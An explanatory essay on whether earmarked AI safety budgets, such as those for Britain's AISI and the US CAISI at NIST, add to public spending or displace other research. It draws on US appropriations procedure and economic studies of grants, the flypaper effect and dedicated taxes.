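# Do earmarked AI safety budgets add to public spending or displace other research?

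## What does it mean for new AI safety money to displace other spending?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and develop methods for doing so. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the budget papers for 2026 and 2027 use CAISI. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists planned work that includes testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity and chemical or biological threats, and analysing leading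 Chinese models. People campaign for these budgets because AI companies otherwise largely police themselves, and because the sums are small. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI, whose products such bodies test, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

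New AI safety money displaces other spending when that spending falls because the new money arrived. If a legislature sets aside another $10 million for AI safety, total spending on safety may rise by less than $10 million. The parent agency might stop paying for a similar team it already had, or a charity might decide that its own funding is no longer needed. The amount of displacement depends a good deal on how the government sets its budget.

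### How the money gets set

The US constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a legislature's legal permission for a government body to spend a stated sum. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the usual steps. Congress adopts a budget resolution, a plan without the force of law, which sets an overall ceiling for the year for each chamber's Appropriations Committee. Each committee divides its ceiling among 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one spending bill to fit its share. Any such total, whether for a bill, a department or a single account, is called a topline.

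The Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* explains that the Budget Act bars both chambers from considering a bill that would breach one of these ceilings, though a member has to object before the bar takes effect. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the interim House ceiling for the bill that funds NIST is $77.341 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves Numerous FY27 Subcommittee Allocations*. The same bill came to $78.0 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*. The House subcommittee therefore started with less than the year before, and anything extra for one programme had to come out of another. The bill covers the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation as well as Commerce. The Senate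 Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing "competing priorities" that range from law enforcement to space exploration.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists $82.6 billion for the whole bill in fiscal 2026, counted differently from the $78.0 billion. That total includes $11.1 billion for the Commerce Department, of which $1.85 billion is for NIST, including $1.25 billion for the NIST account that pays for research. An account usually holds one lump sum for a group of similar activities, and agency managers choose how to divide it except where Congress has reserved a part.

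An earmark can set a minimum or a maximum, depending on its wording. In its draft bill for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gives the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which "not less than" $16.4 million must go to enforcing certain trade duties on China. For NIST in fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The CAISI sum is a maximum, so NIST could spend less and still comply.

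The committees may also revise the subcommittees' shares during the year, and in a year without a budget resolution there may be no enforceable overall limit. Britain also has ceilings, which the Treasury sets for whole departments, usually for several years at a time. AISI has to fit within the limit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it competes most directly for money with other science and technology programmes, whereas CAISI's closest competitors include the FBI.

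News stories use "funding" loosely for authorising, appropriating and spending, which are separate acts. Authorising a programme gives it a legal basis, often with a suggested amount, but provides no money. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. Under House and Senate rules, the authorised amount limits later appropriations, but Congress could enact either figure and still appropriate $10 million, or nothing.

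An appropriation lets an agency sign contracts and hire staff, but the Treasury may not make the resulting payments, known as outlays, until a later year. After the president signs the act and before NIST spends the money, the executive branch also reviews the agency's spend plan.

Congress also tends to pass its spending bills late. From fiscal 1977 to fiscal 2023 it enacted all its regular spending bills on time in only four years, most recently for fiscal 1997. It covers the gap with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that typically funds agencies at the previous year's rate and bars them from starting new programmes, except where Congress specifies otherwise. Agencies are now funded by one that expires on 11 December. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) says another is the most likely outcome, because neither chamber has finished its full-year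 bills. Any increase for AI safety in fiscal 2027 is so far only a proposal.

### Earmarks, and what they change

In the broad sense, an earmark is a condition that reserves money for one purpose. Legislators can attach the condition to a tax. *Dedicating Tax Revenue* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) reports that in 2005 Alabama earmarked 84 per cent of its state revenue and Rhode Island 4 per cent, and that the most common earmark across the states was fuel tax reserved for highways. Legislators can also attach the condition to spending, as with the $16.4 million for trade duties. In Washington, the word usually has the narrower meaning of money that members of Congress direct to a named local project, such as a building at a particular university. Money for a safety institute is an earmark only in the broad sense.

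Both sorts can sit in the same account, so a rise in the account's total can hide a cut within it. Gates and Szakal's figures show NIST's research account growing from $857.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,249.2 million in fiscal 2026. Local projects, which had received nothing the year before, took $405.3 million of the 2026 total, while funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million.

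Economists have long doubted that earmarks in the broad sense have much effect, because money is fungible. The recipient can use earmarked money for other ends by cutting its own spending on the earmarked purpose. For example, a state might raise $50 million from a lottery and reserve it for schools. It could spend all the lottery money on schools while moving $50 million of ordinary tax revenue from schools to roads. The state would have kept its promise, but schools would have no more money than before. Crowley and Hoffer suggest that some politicians like earmarks for this reason, since a tax "for schools" is easier to win support for than a tax for general use.

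To judge whether an earmark displaced other spending, we need a baseline, which is the amount each purpose would have received without the earmark. Nobody can observe that amount, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. NIST's laboratory programmes received $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million and the House committee proposed $725.4 million. The committee's proposal is $118.5 million below the previous year's funding and $3.8 million below the request.

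Crowding out is a fall in other spending, public or private, that the new money causes. Crowding in is a rise in other spending that the new money causes, as when a new public testing centre leads companies to spend more on their own tests. A cut made alongside new spending is not necessarily crowding out, because it might have happened anyway. For example, the fiscal 2027 request would take about $115 million from NIST's laboratory programmes while adding $17 million for CAISI inside them. If the administration wanted to shrink the laboratories regardless, it might have cut them as much or more without CAISI, in which case the $17 million displaced little or nothing.

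The displacement rate is the share of the new money matched by cuts elsewhere that it caused. It means little until one says where the cuts fell. There are five main possibilities:

- The agency's existing safety work. Managers move a testing team they already had onto the new budget line and use the freed money for something else.
- The agency's other research. With the account's total fixed, biotechnology or measurement services shrink to make room.
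- Other departments. In the US the loser could be NASA or the federal prisons, which share a bill with NIST. If the committees shift the ceilings themselves, it could be a programme in a different bill altogether.
- Taxes or borrowing. The topline rises by the full amount, no programme loses, and taxpayers cover the cost now or later.
- Private or charitable safety work. A foundation that used to pay for outside evaluations moves on to another cause, or an AI company trims its own testing.

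Official budget documents can help with the public items on this list when the accounts are detailed enough. They contain almost nothing on the private item, so a study that relies on them alone will tend to miss it.

The net addition to AI safety spending is the new money minus the existing public and private spending on AI safety that it displaces. To measure the net addition to research as a whole, one would also subtract any cuts the new money caused in other fields, such as biotechnology.

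### The same $10 million, counted two ways

A hypothetical agency shows how much the two counts can differ. It spends $5 million of its $100 million research account on AI safety and $95 million on everything else, and without an earmark it would do the same next year. The legislature now reserves $10 million for AI safety. The table shows three possible outcomes, in millions of dollars.

| | No earmark | Total fixed, other research pays | Total fixed, old safety work relabelled | Total raised by 10 |
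|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Other research | 95 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| All research | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Net addition to safety | – | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Net addition to all research | – | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When the $10 million comes from other research budgets, it is fully additional to safety spending but adds nothing to total research spending. A safety campaigner could truthfully call that a complete success, and a materials scientist would also be right to call it a transfer. They disagree about whether to count safety spending or all research spending, and better data would not settle that.

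Relabelling is harder to spot. The agency counts the $5 million it already spends on AI safety towards the reserved $10 million, so safety spending rises by only $5 million, half the announced amount. The agency has still formally complied, since it now spends $10 million on AI safety.

The answers also depend on the assumption in the "no earmark" column. If the agency had already planned to raise safety spending to $12 million, a final figure of $15 million would be a net addition of $3 million, even though safety spending had tripled in a year.

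### "It would have happened anyway"

People who judge a campaign often ask what would have happened anyway. This can mean whether the legislature would have passed the appropriation without the campaign, which depends on legislators and ministers and can be studied through votes, budget requests and the timing of decisions. It can also mean what other spending the appropriation displaced once it passed. That depends on the budget officials who later fit spending within the total, and the evidence is in account totals and spend plans.

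Whether new money adds to safety spending and whether a campaign caused the appropriation are separate questions, and they can have opposite answers. A minister might decide to found an institute before any campaigner has written to her, and pay for it by borrowing. The whole sum is then additional to safety spending, but the campaign deserves no credit for it. Alternatively, a campaign might win a close vote that would otherwise have been lost, after which the agency closes its old safety team to pay for the new one. In that case the campaign caused the appropriation, but safety spending does not rise.

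CAISI's proposed increase raises both questions. The administration put the extra $17 million in its own budget request, so if Congress provides it, a campaign claiming credit would need to show that the money would have been at risk without its help. That evidence would not show whose budget shrank. Similarly, Obernolte's attempt to secure $100 million is decent evidence of support in Congress, but the appropriators who would have to fit the money under a spending ceiling sit on a different committee.

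Mixing up the questions can lead an evaluator to subtract the same money twice. Suppose a campaign is wholly responsible for a $10 million appropriation, and without it the agency would have spent $4 million of its own on the same work. The campaign has added $6 million to safety spending. An evaluator might cut the campaign's credit to $6 million because 40 per cent of the work would have happened anyway, then subtract the same $4 million again for displacement. The evaluator would report $2 million, a third of the true figure.

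## When can a government undo an earmark?

How far a government body can undo an earmark depends on how much it already wanted to spend on the purpose. Economists usually model this with a recipient that has its own budget and preferences. The recipient must spend the earmarked money on the stated purpose, but it can cut its own spending on that purpose as much as it likes.

Suppose a public body has $100 million and prefers to put 10 per cent of whatever it has into AI safety, so it spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on other things. A legislature then gives it another $8 million reserved for safety. The body now has $108 million and wants to spend $10.8 million of it on safety. It spends the reserved $8 million as required and cuts its own contribution from $10 million to $2.8 million. Safety spending rises by only $0.8 million, and the other $7.2 million, or 90 per cent of the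 earmark, in effect funds other things. The condition makes no difference, because the body would have chosen the same budget if it had received the $8 million without the condition.

Suppose the earmark is $20 million instead. The body has $120 million and would like to spend $12 million on safety, but the law requires it to spend at least $20 million. It cuts its own safety spending to zero. Safety spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, and the other half of the earmark in effect funds other work. An earmark like this binds, meaning the recipient spends more on the purpose than it would have chosen with the same total and no condition.

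An earmark starts to bind when it exceeds what the recipient would choose to spend on the purpose out of its whole budget, including the new money. If the recipient's budget before the earmark is B and it prefers to spend a share s of its total on the purpose, that happens at sB/(1 − s), or about $11.1 million here. Below that point, each earmarked dollar adds s dollars to safety spending, or ten cents in this case. Above it, each further dollar adds a full dollar, because the recipient has no more of its own money to withdraw from safety. A $16 million earmark therefore adds $6 million to safety, over seven times as much as an $8 million one. An evaluator who measured the displacement rate on a small earmark and applied it to a large one would greatly underestimate how much the large one adds.

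To undo an earmark, the recipient also needs money of its own that it can shift to other uses. Smart and Bird (2009), in *Earmarked grants and accountability in government*, describe a study of Colombia, where national law sets how municipalities must divide their grants. Most communities spent extra grant money almost exactly in the legal proportions. The large cities, which had enough revenue of their own to shift, reallocated much more.

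The model assumes that the earmark sets a minimum, so it does not apply to a maximum like CAISI's. It also leaves out the rules some legislatures add to forbid recipients from cutting their own spending.

### Starting from almost nothing

Most government AI safety programmes are new, which in the model is the best case for an earmark. Suppose the body with $100 million would have spent only $100,000 on safety. A $10 million earmark then binds easily and raises safety spending by $9.9 million. More generally, Smart and Bird state that a grant stops being fungible when the recipient's total spending on the purpose is no more than the grant.

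Whether prior spending was close to zero depends on how broadly one defines the purpose. Few agencies tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities before 2023. But if the purpose is making AI reliable and measurable, NIST already does a good deal of that work under its $55 million minimum for AI research, and managers could probably relabel some of it as safety. The more vaguely an earmark is worded, the more easily an agency can satisfy it with existing work.

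The agency's baseline safety spending can also grow past the earmark. If AI becomes more important to its work, the agency might choose to spend 15 per cent of its budget on safety, even without instructions from the legislature. A $10 million earmark would then no longer bind, because the agency would have spent $15 million without it and spends $16.5 million with it. Smart and Bird describe a similar life cycle in grant programmes, where central governments set tight conditions to start a new activity and loosen them once it is established. Canada, for example, paid a fixed share of provincial health spending from 1966, then replaced this with a block grant in 1977.

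### The committee above the agency

In the cases so far, the earmark came on top of the agency's existing budget. If the total budget is fixed instead, the agency can count its existing safety work towards the earmark and must take the rest from its other research. An agency with no earlier safety spending has to take the whole sum from its other work. An earmark is therefore most likely to increase safety spending in the same agencies where, under a fixed total, it takes the most money from other research.

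The people who set the topline also have preferences, so the same model applies to them. Imagine a committee that divides $1,000 million among several agencies and prefers to give 10 per cent to one that does no safety work. The committee must now find $20 million for safety work at that agency. The table shows possible outcomes in millions of dollars.

| | Safety | Agency's other research | Other agencies | Total |
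|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earmark | 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling rises by 20, agency gets all of it | 20 | 100 | 900 | 1,020 |
| Ceiling rises by 20, agency kept at 10 per cent | 20 | 82 | 918 | 1,020 |
| Ceiling fixed, agency kept at 10 per cent | 20 | 80 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling fixed, agency's other research protected | 20 | 100 | 880 | 1,000 |

Safety research gets its $20 million in every case with an earmark. In the third row, the committee has an extra $20 million, but it cares about the agency's total budget and not how the agency spends it. Although the agency complies fully with the earmark, its share of $1,020 million is $102 million, so the committee cuts the agency's other research by $18 million and gives that money to other agencies.

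The crux is whether the committee thinks of AI safety as a separate national purpose or as one more thing that the agency does. If it is a separate purpose, the committee has no reason to make the agency's other lines pay. I know of no way to settle this from theory. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026)

 models a similar problem for charitable gifts, in which a budget authority moves its own spending around donations tied to a purpose. The outcome there also turns on what the authority has committed to keep spending.

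In Congress, the committee that sets an agency's total often writes the earmark in the same bill. It decides both amounts together, so it isn't evading the earmark. The earmark displaces whatever extra money the committee would have given the agency's other work if it had not earmarked money for safety. The earmark may also affect the agency's total. If Crowley and Hoffer are right that voters accept tax rises more readily for popular programmes, an earmark could bring in money that the government could not otherwise have raised.

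### Partly convertible grants

The basic model lets recipients cut their own spending freely but assumes that they spend the reserved money honestly. Gramlich and Galper (1973), in *State and Local Fiscal Behavior and Federal Grant Policy*, distinguished types of grant that earlier studies had lumped together, but still took the legal terms at face value. McGuire (1978), in *A Method for Estimating the Effect of a Subsidy*, argued that nobody can work out a grant's effect from its legal terms, because officials have many ways to turn reserved money into money they can spend as they like. They can charge more overheads to the subsidised programme, redefine which spending counts towards it, or shift capital spending between years. The donor's officials may not resist much, since they look bad if they end the fiscal year with money uncommitted.

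McGuire supposed that the recipient converts a fixed share of each grant, φ, into free money, and that the rest acts as a discount on the earmarked purpose. If φ is 0.7, the $8 million earmark from the first example becomes $5.6 million of free money and a $2.4 million discount. The body now has $105.6 million to spend as it likes and puts 10 per cent of it, $10.56 million, into safety. The discount brings the total to $12.96 million, so safety spending rises by $2.96 million instead of $0.8 million. This assumes that the body spends the same 10 per cent however large the discount is. A body that responded less to price would use part of the discount to reduce its own contribution, so safety spending would rise by less.

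McGuire estimated from data on education aid in 48 US states from 1964 to 1971 that local officials could spend about 70 per cent of the aid as they liked. In one version of the estimate, the share rose from 55 per cent in 1964–67 to 79 per cent in 1968–71, which he took as a sign that officials were getting better at avoiding the conditions. The 70 per cent figure depends on some judgement, because the results of his simplest regression also roughly fitted strictly policed grants that left officials no choice. McGuire rejected that reading because officials had so many ways around the rules.

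Overheads matter most for a new safety institute. An agency with no earlier safety team has no existing safety spending to cut, but it can still charge the institute for an inflated share of the cost of its computers, buildings and lawyers. Its accounts would still record every dollar as safety spending.

### Why money sticks anyway

In a wider version of the model, a government can also use a grant to cut taxes. In 1971, the economists David Bradford and Wallace Oates worked out the benchmark for lump-sum grants, whose size does not depend on what the recipient spends. If a town's government does what its voters want, a grant to the town has the same effect as giving the money to residents. Residents would spend most of the money on themselves, so the town would use most of the grant to cut taxes and spend only a little of it on services. The result is weaker when the town also receives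 a matching grant, under which the donor adds money in proportion to local spending.

*The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) compares this prediction with evidence that an extra dollar of private income raises local public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grant typically raises it by between 30 cents and a full dollar. Arthur Okun named this pattern the flypaper effect because money seems to stick where it hits.

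Most of this research is about whether grants stay in public budgets or go back to taxpayers. With an AI safety earmark, the money also has to stay on AI safety within an agency that cannot cut taxes. Some explanations of the flypaper effect apply there much better than others.

One possible explanation is that researchers misclassified some grants. Matching grants make each extra unit of a service cheaper for the recipient, so they should raise spending more than lump sums do. Counting them as lump sums would therefore overstate how much lump sums raise spending. Inman reports that the effect remained when researchers classified the grants correctly.

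Statistical bias is a harder problem. Researchers may underestimate the effect of private income, for example if richer residents volunteer more and so need fewer paid services. Inman responds that an extra dollar of income should add no more than 15 cents to public spending, because state and local governments spent at most 15 per cent of income in the period most studies cover, and demand for basic services should grow no faster than income. Most estimates of the effect of an extra dollar of grants are higher than 15 cents.

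Grants may also go to places that already wanted to spend. In the economist Brian Knight's model of US highway funding, the legislator who writes the bill buys votes with grants, and the cheapest votes come from states that value highways most, which would have built more roads anyway. When Knight used legislators' seniority and party to isolate grants unrelated to local demand, he could reject a dollar-for-dollar increase in spending. *On the effects of intergovernmental grants* (Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2024) mentions his suggestion that some flypaper effects are statistical artefacts, but Inman stresses that Knight could not rule out a partial effect. The same bias probably affects AI safety, since legislators are more likely to give safety money to agencies whose managers already want to do the work.

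Voters might misunderstand the grant. Suppose services cost $100 a head and a fixed grant covers $40. Residents pay $60 and may conclude that services cost them 60 cents on the dollar, although they would pay the full cost of any additional services. They then vote for too much spending. *Lump-Sum Intergovernmental Grants Have Price Effects* shows that Oates's version of this idea always produces a flypaper effect. But the idea has done badly in tests. Voters who made this mistake should want less as the price they think they face rises, and the studies that Inman reviews found the opposite. It would also be an odd mistake for an agency's budget office to make.

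Mental accounts are more plausible inside an agency. Under this theory, people treat grants as public money and wages as private money, and seldom think about moving money between the two. Choi, Laibson and Madrian, in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, found something similar among employees saving for retirement. When the firm chose how to invest its contributions, employees ignored that choice in investing their own. Once they controlled both, they considered them together. The evidence on governments is mixed. Large school districts in New York kept all of an extra dollar of state aid, but small ones treated aid much like local income. Inman considers this enough to reject a strict version of the theory. A looser version could still hold for a manager who runs a budget line called "AI safety" and has never had reason to compare it with the others.

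Some newer models explain why grants raise public spending without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. Taxes do more economic damage per dollar as rates rise. A grant lets a government lower its rates, which makes the remaining taxes less harmful and extra public spending more worthwhile. The difficulty, according to Lago and colleagues, is that estimates of this damage vary greatly. The argument applies to Congress or the Treasury, which set taxes, but not to NIST.

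Vegh and Vuletin (2011), in *Unsticking the flypaper effect in an uncertain world*, argue that grants raise public spending more than private income does because they spread risk. A province lives mainly on its residents' private income, which is uncertain. When that income rises, the province depends on it even more heavily, so it saves more as a precaution. A grant gives the province another source of income, so it saves less and spends more, including on public services. If this is right, the effect should shrink as grants and private income move more closely together, and Vegh and Vuletin found that pattern in Argentina and Brazil. They studied grants with no conditions, so their model explains why money stays in public budgets but not why it would stay with one programme.

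Inman favours a political explanation. Voters can't specify in advance everything that officials must do with public money, so officials have some freedom to keep it. They have more freedom in large governments, where the effect looks strongest. Two of the political models he cites, including Knight's, mainly explain why grants go to governments that are willing to spend, which makes the measured effect too large but doesn't make money stick. Monica Singhal's model is closer to the case of an earmark. As *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* describes it, money is not fully fungible because the groups that raise it keep dealing with the politicians who control it. This explanation seems the most relevant to AI safety, because an agency that diverted the money would have to face the campaigners and legislators who won it, and they could make trouble for the agency at the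 next budget.

That protection lasts only while somebody is paying attention. Lago and colleagues cite a German study in which grants stuck mainly in the short run, while long-run behaviour came closer to the standard theory. AI safety institutes are only a few years old, so their early budgets may overstate how much of the money will stick in the long run.

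## How much earmarked money has stuck to its purpose in past cases?

Economists usually report the answer in cents per dollar. If an extra dollar reserved for schools raises school spending by 100 cents, it displaced nothing. If spending rises by more than 100 cents, the state added money of its own. Published estimates range from below zero to about 300 cents. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the things funded, such as roads and clinics. Much of it comes from the researchers' choice of comparison, and some figures that people compare don't measure the same thing.

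The benchmark for a failed earmark should also be above zero, because a recipient like the body in the last section would put part of any unreserved dollar into the purpose.

### Grants between governments

Hines and Thaler (1995) reviewed the older evidence on grants to US states. Standard theory implied that most states would spend 5 to 10 cents of an unconditional federal dollar on public services, yet some estimates came close to the full dollar. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, lists 14 estimates adapted from their review, 13 American and one Canadian. They range from 25 cents of public spending per grant dollar, Gramlich and Galper's figure for ten large cities in the 1960s, to $1.70 for 136 local governments in Virginia in 1981, and four are above a dollar. In the same studies, an extra dollar of private income never raised public spending by more than 17 cents. Crowley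 and Hoffer put the usual range for grants at 30 to 70 cents, with a median of about 45.

Most of these studies compare places that got large grants with places that got small ones, or follow the same places over time. An estimate of 45 cents on the dollar means that taxpayers got the other 55 cents back, so it can't show whether money stays with one programme inside an agency.

The comparisons can also mislead if some places got more because of what they wanted. Inman describes four attempts to find grants whose size did not depend on what the recipient wanted.

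Nora Gordon studied a federal programme that gives school districts money according to how many poor children they have. The government updates its counts after each ten-year census, so some districts suddenly get more. In the first year, their spending rose by a dollar for each extra dollar they received. After three years, most of the extra money had gone back to residents as lower local taxes.

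Helen Ladd found that when the federal tax reform of 1986 brought state governments extra revenue, their spending rose by 40 cents per dollar, against 3 cents per extra dollar of private income. In Sweden, Matz Dahlberg and colleagues studied a rule that gave extra aid to municipalities that had lost more than 2 per cent of their population to out-migration over ten years. Municipalities just short of the threshold got none of this aid but were otherwise much like those just past it. Spending rose by the full amount of the aid, and local taxes didn't fall.

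Of the four studies, only Monica Singhal's follows money to a small, specific cause. US states received large payments from a 1998 legal settlement with the tobacco industry, and they spent about 20 cents of each dollar on tobacco control. The states were free to spend the money as they liked, so the other 80 cents was not diverted. Twenty cents is a lot, because an extra dollar of private income added nothing to spending on the same programmes.

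Inman reports that the effects on spending lasted in the studies by Ladd, Singhal and Dahlberg, but not in Gordon's. Byron Lutz found substantial crowding out in New Hampshire, where a court-ordered reform in 1999 led to unrestricted state transfers to towns. Small recipients with their own local taxes seem more likely to return the money to taxpayers, which fits Inman's view that large governments have more freedom to keep it.

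Money can also go missing before it reaches its purpose. Inman cites work by Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson on Uganda, where the central government sent money for schools through district offices. At first only 15 cents of each dollar reached the schools. The government then published the allocations and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending, and the share rose to 85 cents without any change to the grant's formal purpose. The remaining 15 cents plausibly covered administration.

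### The states that wanted roads anyway

In 1983 the governor of Massachusetts planned to put an elevated motorway in Boston underground, a project known as the Big Dig. Two years later Thomas O'Neill, a Massachusetts congressman and Speaker of the House, secured federal money for it. Between 1991 and 1998 the state spent $6 billion on the project, more than on all its other highways combined. Federal highway grants to Massachusetts and the state's highway spending moved together closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Knight points out that the state's wish for the project drove both, so the correlation doesn't prove that grants raise spending.

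He argues that this happens all the time because the cheapest votes for a highway bill come from states that want roads. Such a state loses nothing when its federal taxes come back as a road grant. A state that doesn't much want roads has to receive more than it paid in, to make up for the money being restricted to roads.

A simple regression will then mistake appetite for effect. Suppose a state truly spends a share β of any extra dollar on roads, whether the dollar arrives as a grant or as private income. In Knight's model, the regression will estimate the effect of a grant dollar as

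β + (1 − β) × P × (σμ / σA) × ρ

P is the price of public services relative to private goods, σμ is how much states differ in their preference for roads, σA is how much their grants differ, and ρ is the correlation between preference and grants. If β is 0.05, P is 1, σμ equals σA, and ρ is 0.9, the regression gives an estimate of about 90 cents when the true value is 5 cents. The formula assumes that private income is unrelated to both preference and grants.

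To get around this, Knight needed an instrument, meaning something that changed a state's grant without changing its demand for roads. He used three measures of the political power of each state's delegation to Congress, calculated separately for the House and the Senate: the share of members on the committees that write the highway bill, the share in the majority party, and members' average length of service. If a state's grant rises because its senator has gained seniority, the increase is nearly unrelated to the state's demand for roads.

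The study covered 47 states from 1983 to 1997. A simple regression gave $1.69 of highway spending per dollar of grant. Comparing each state with itself over time and controlling for factors such as the number of drivers lowered the figure to 97 cents. Using only the part of the grants that the political variables predicted lowered it to 12 cents, compared with 1 cent per dollar of private income. If the 12-cent figure is right, federal road money mostly paid for state tax cuts.

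The last step is much weaker than the one before it. The margin of error on the 12 cents runs from about minus 70 cents to plus 94, so Knight could rule out a full dollar but little else. The political variables he used as instruments barely predicted the grants, and states with more influence in the House got slightly less money when they should have got more. Knight argued that weak instruments tend to pull an estimate towards the simple regression's, which is higher here, so the true figure should be below 12 cents. But the estimate also varied a good deal when he changed the data source and the choice of instruments, reaching 74 cents in one version.

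Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced Knight's 12 cents using his data. They then switched to a different source for the grants, adjusted for local prices, and removed the effects of anything common to all states in the same year, such as a recession or a change in federal policy. This raised the estimate to 54 cents for the same states and years, and extending the data to 2018 raised it to $1.61.

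They also replaced the political instruments with the formulas Congress uses to distribute most highway money, which depend on such things as miles of road, traffic and fuel tax payments, with a three-year lag. These formulas predicted grants far more strongly than politics did. With them, the estimate was $1.16 in the same year and between $1.24 and $1.33 over six years, so states seem to have added money of their own.

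The formula is an imperfect instrument, because a state with growing demand for roads will build more of them, and the extra miles earn it a larger grant a few years later. Leduc and Wilson partly deal with this by allowing each state its own trend, which hardly changes the result. On balance, their estimate looks better than Knight's for highways, and his 12 cents is a poor basis for a general rule. Leduc and Wilson note that the Congressional Budget Office had used higher estimates of crowding out because of Knight's work.

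The 2009 stimulus package was a harder test because Congress waived the usual rule that states pay 20 per cent of a highway project's cost, and state budgets were collapsing, so states had both the means and the motive to divert the money. Leduc and Wilson (2015), in *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?*, compared states that received more money per head with those that received less. One of their instruments was the motorway mileage that a 1944 federal plan had proposed for each state, which still predicted grants more than 60 years later. State highway spending rose by about 80 cents per dollar of grants in the first full year and by a total of $2 to $3 per dollar by 2012.

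The comparison between states suggests that highway spending would have fallen without the federal grants. National spending was roughly flat from 2008 to 2011 even though announced grants jumped by nearly 50 per cent in 2009, so several economists concluded that the grants had replaced states' own highway spending. Judging a safety institute's budget by whether its parent agency's total went up risks the same error.

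States where the public works industry gave a larger share of political donations spent more of their stimulus grants on roads, which supports the last section's idea that money sticks when somebody is watching it. In the 2022 paper, states with above-average savings spent about 15 cents more per grant dollar over six years than states with low savings. Leduc and Wilson suggest that states with little in reserve are under more pressure to divert grants. NIST is in a similar position, since the 2027 proposals would cut its laboratories by more than $100 million.

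### Does Knight's argument survive?

Knight's estimate has not held up well, but his point about who gets grants has held up. The fall from $1.69 to 97 cents came from comparing each state with itself over time, not from his weak instruments, so a large part of the simple estimate reflected lasting differences between states. Some of those differences will come from need rather than taste, since a thinly populated state has more road per resident to maintain.

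Grants can go to the places that most want to spend even without vote-buying. Howard Chernick found that communities offering to pay more of the cost themselves tended to win larger federal grants for water and sewers. Knight adds that a legislature that only wanted to spend well would also send money where demand was strongest. Highway funding may involve an unusual amount of bargaining, but this problem arises with grants almost everywhere.

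This could mislead an evaluator of AI safety spending. Suppose agency A would have spent $6 million on safety next year without an earmark, and agency B would have spent nothing. The legislature gives A an earmark of $10 million because A has the staff and has been asking for the money. A then withdraws $5 million of its own and spends $11 million in total, while B still spends nothing. An evaluator comparing the two agencies would conclude that the earmark produced $11 million of safety work, when it added only $5 million. Comparing A with its own past spending would help only if A's plans hadn't changed, and an agency that lobbies for a new programme has usually changed its plans.

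### Dedicated taxes

When a state earmarks a tax for a purpose, the same legislature usually sets the earmark and writes the budget that could undo it. Congress's funding of NIST resembles this arrangement more than it resembles a grant from one government to another.

Crowley and Hoffer tested 15 combinations of tax and purpose in 49 states, using data for 1988, 1993 and 2005. Eight had no statistically detectable effect on spending for the intended purpose, and two had a negative effect. The clearest success was sales tax reserved for local governments, which received 83 cents of each dollar. Each dollar of income tax reserved for education raised education spending by 56 cents. Each dollar of sales tax reserved for education raised it by 23 cents, though that increase could be due to chance, and spending on everything else rose by 73 cents.

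States spent about 30 cents on education from each dollar they raised without an earmark. Compared with those dollars, each earmarked income tax dollar therefore added 26 cents more to education spending, and each earmarked sales tax dollar added no more.

The individual estimates should be read with caution. A finding of "no effect" often means that the data were too thin to tell. The estimate for fuel tax reserved for highways is 26 cents per dollar, with an error range of about minus 13 to plus 65 cents, so the true effect could be substantial or zero. Nearly every state reserves almost all its fuel tax for roads (the median in 2005 was 95.9 per cent), which leaves few states to compare them with. Some of the other figures can't be right as they stand. A dollar of alcohol tax reserved for education supposedly raised education spending by more than $15. Alcohol taxes bring in little money,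 so the figure probably reflects some other difference between the states that reserve them for schools and those that don't. Crowley and Hoffer allowed for differences between regions but not for lasting differences between individual states, so Knight's problem applies here too.

Results from other studies of dedicated taxes vary just as widely. Crowley and Hoffer report that Richard Dye and Therese McGuire found earmarked revenue had very limited effects on education, highway and local government spending. Todd Nesbit and Steven Kraft found that highway spending rose by about a dollar for each earmarked dollar, while Rajeev Goel and Michael Nelson found that states spent $2.54 less on roads for each dollar of fuel tax they moved into general funds.

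State lotteries give a cleaner comparison, because some states reserve the proceeds for schools, some for other things, and some not at all. William Evans and Ping Zhang found that an extra dollar of lottery revenue raised school spending by 60 to 80 cents in 16 states that reserved the proceeds for schools, which was 20 to 30 cents more than in states with no earmark. Neva Novarro put the difference at 36 cents.

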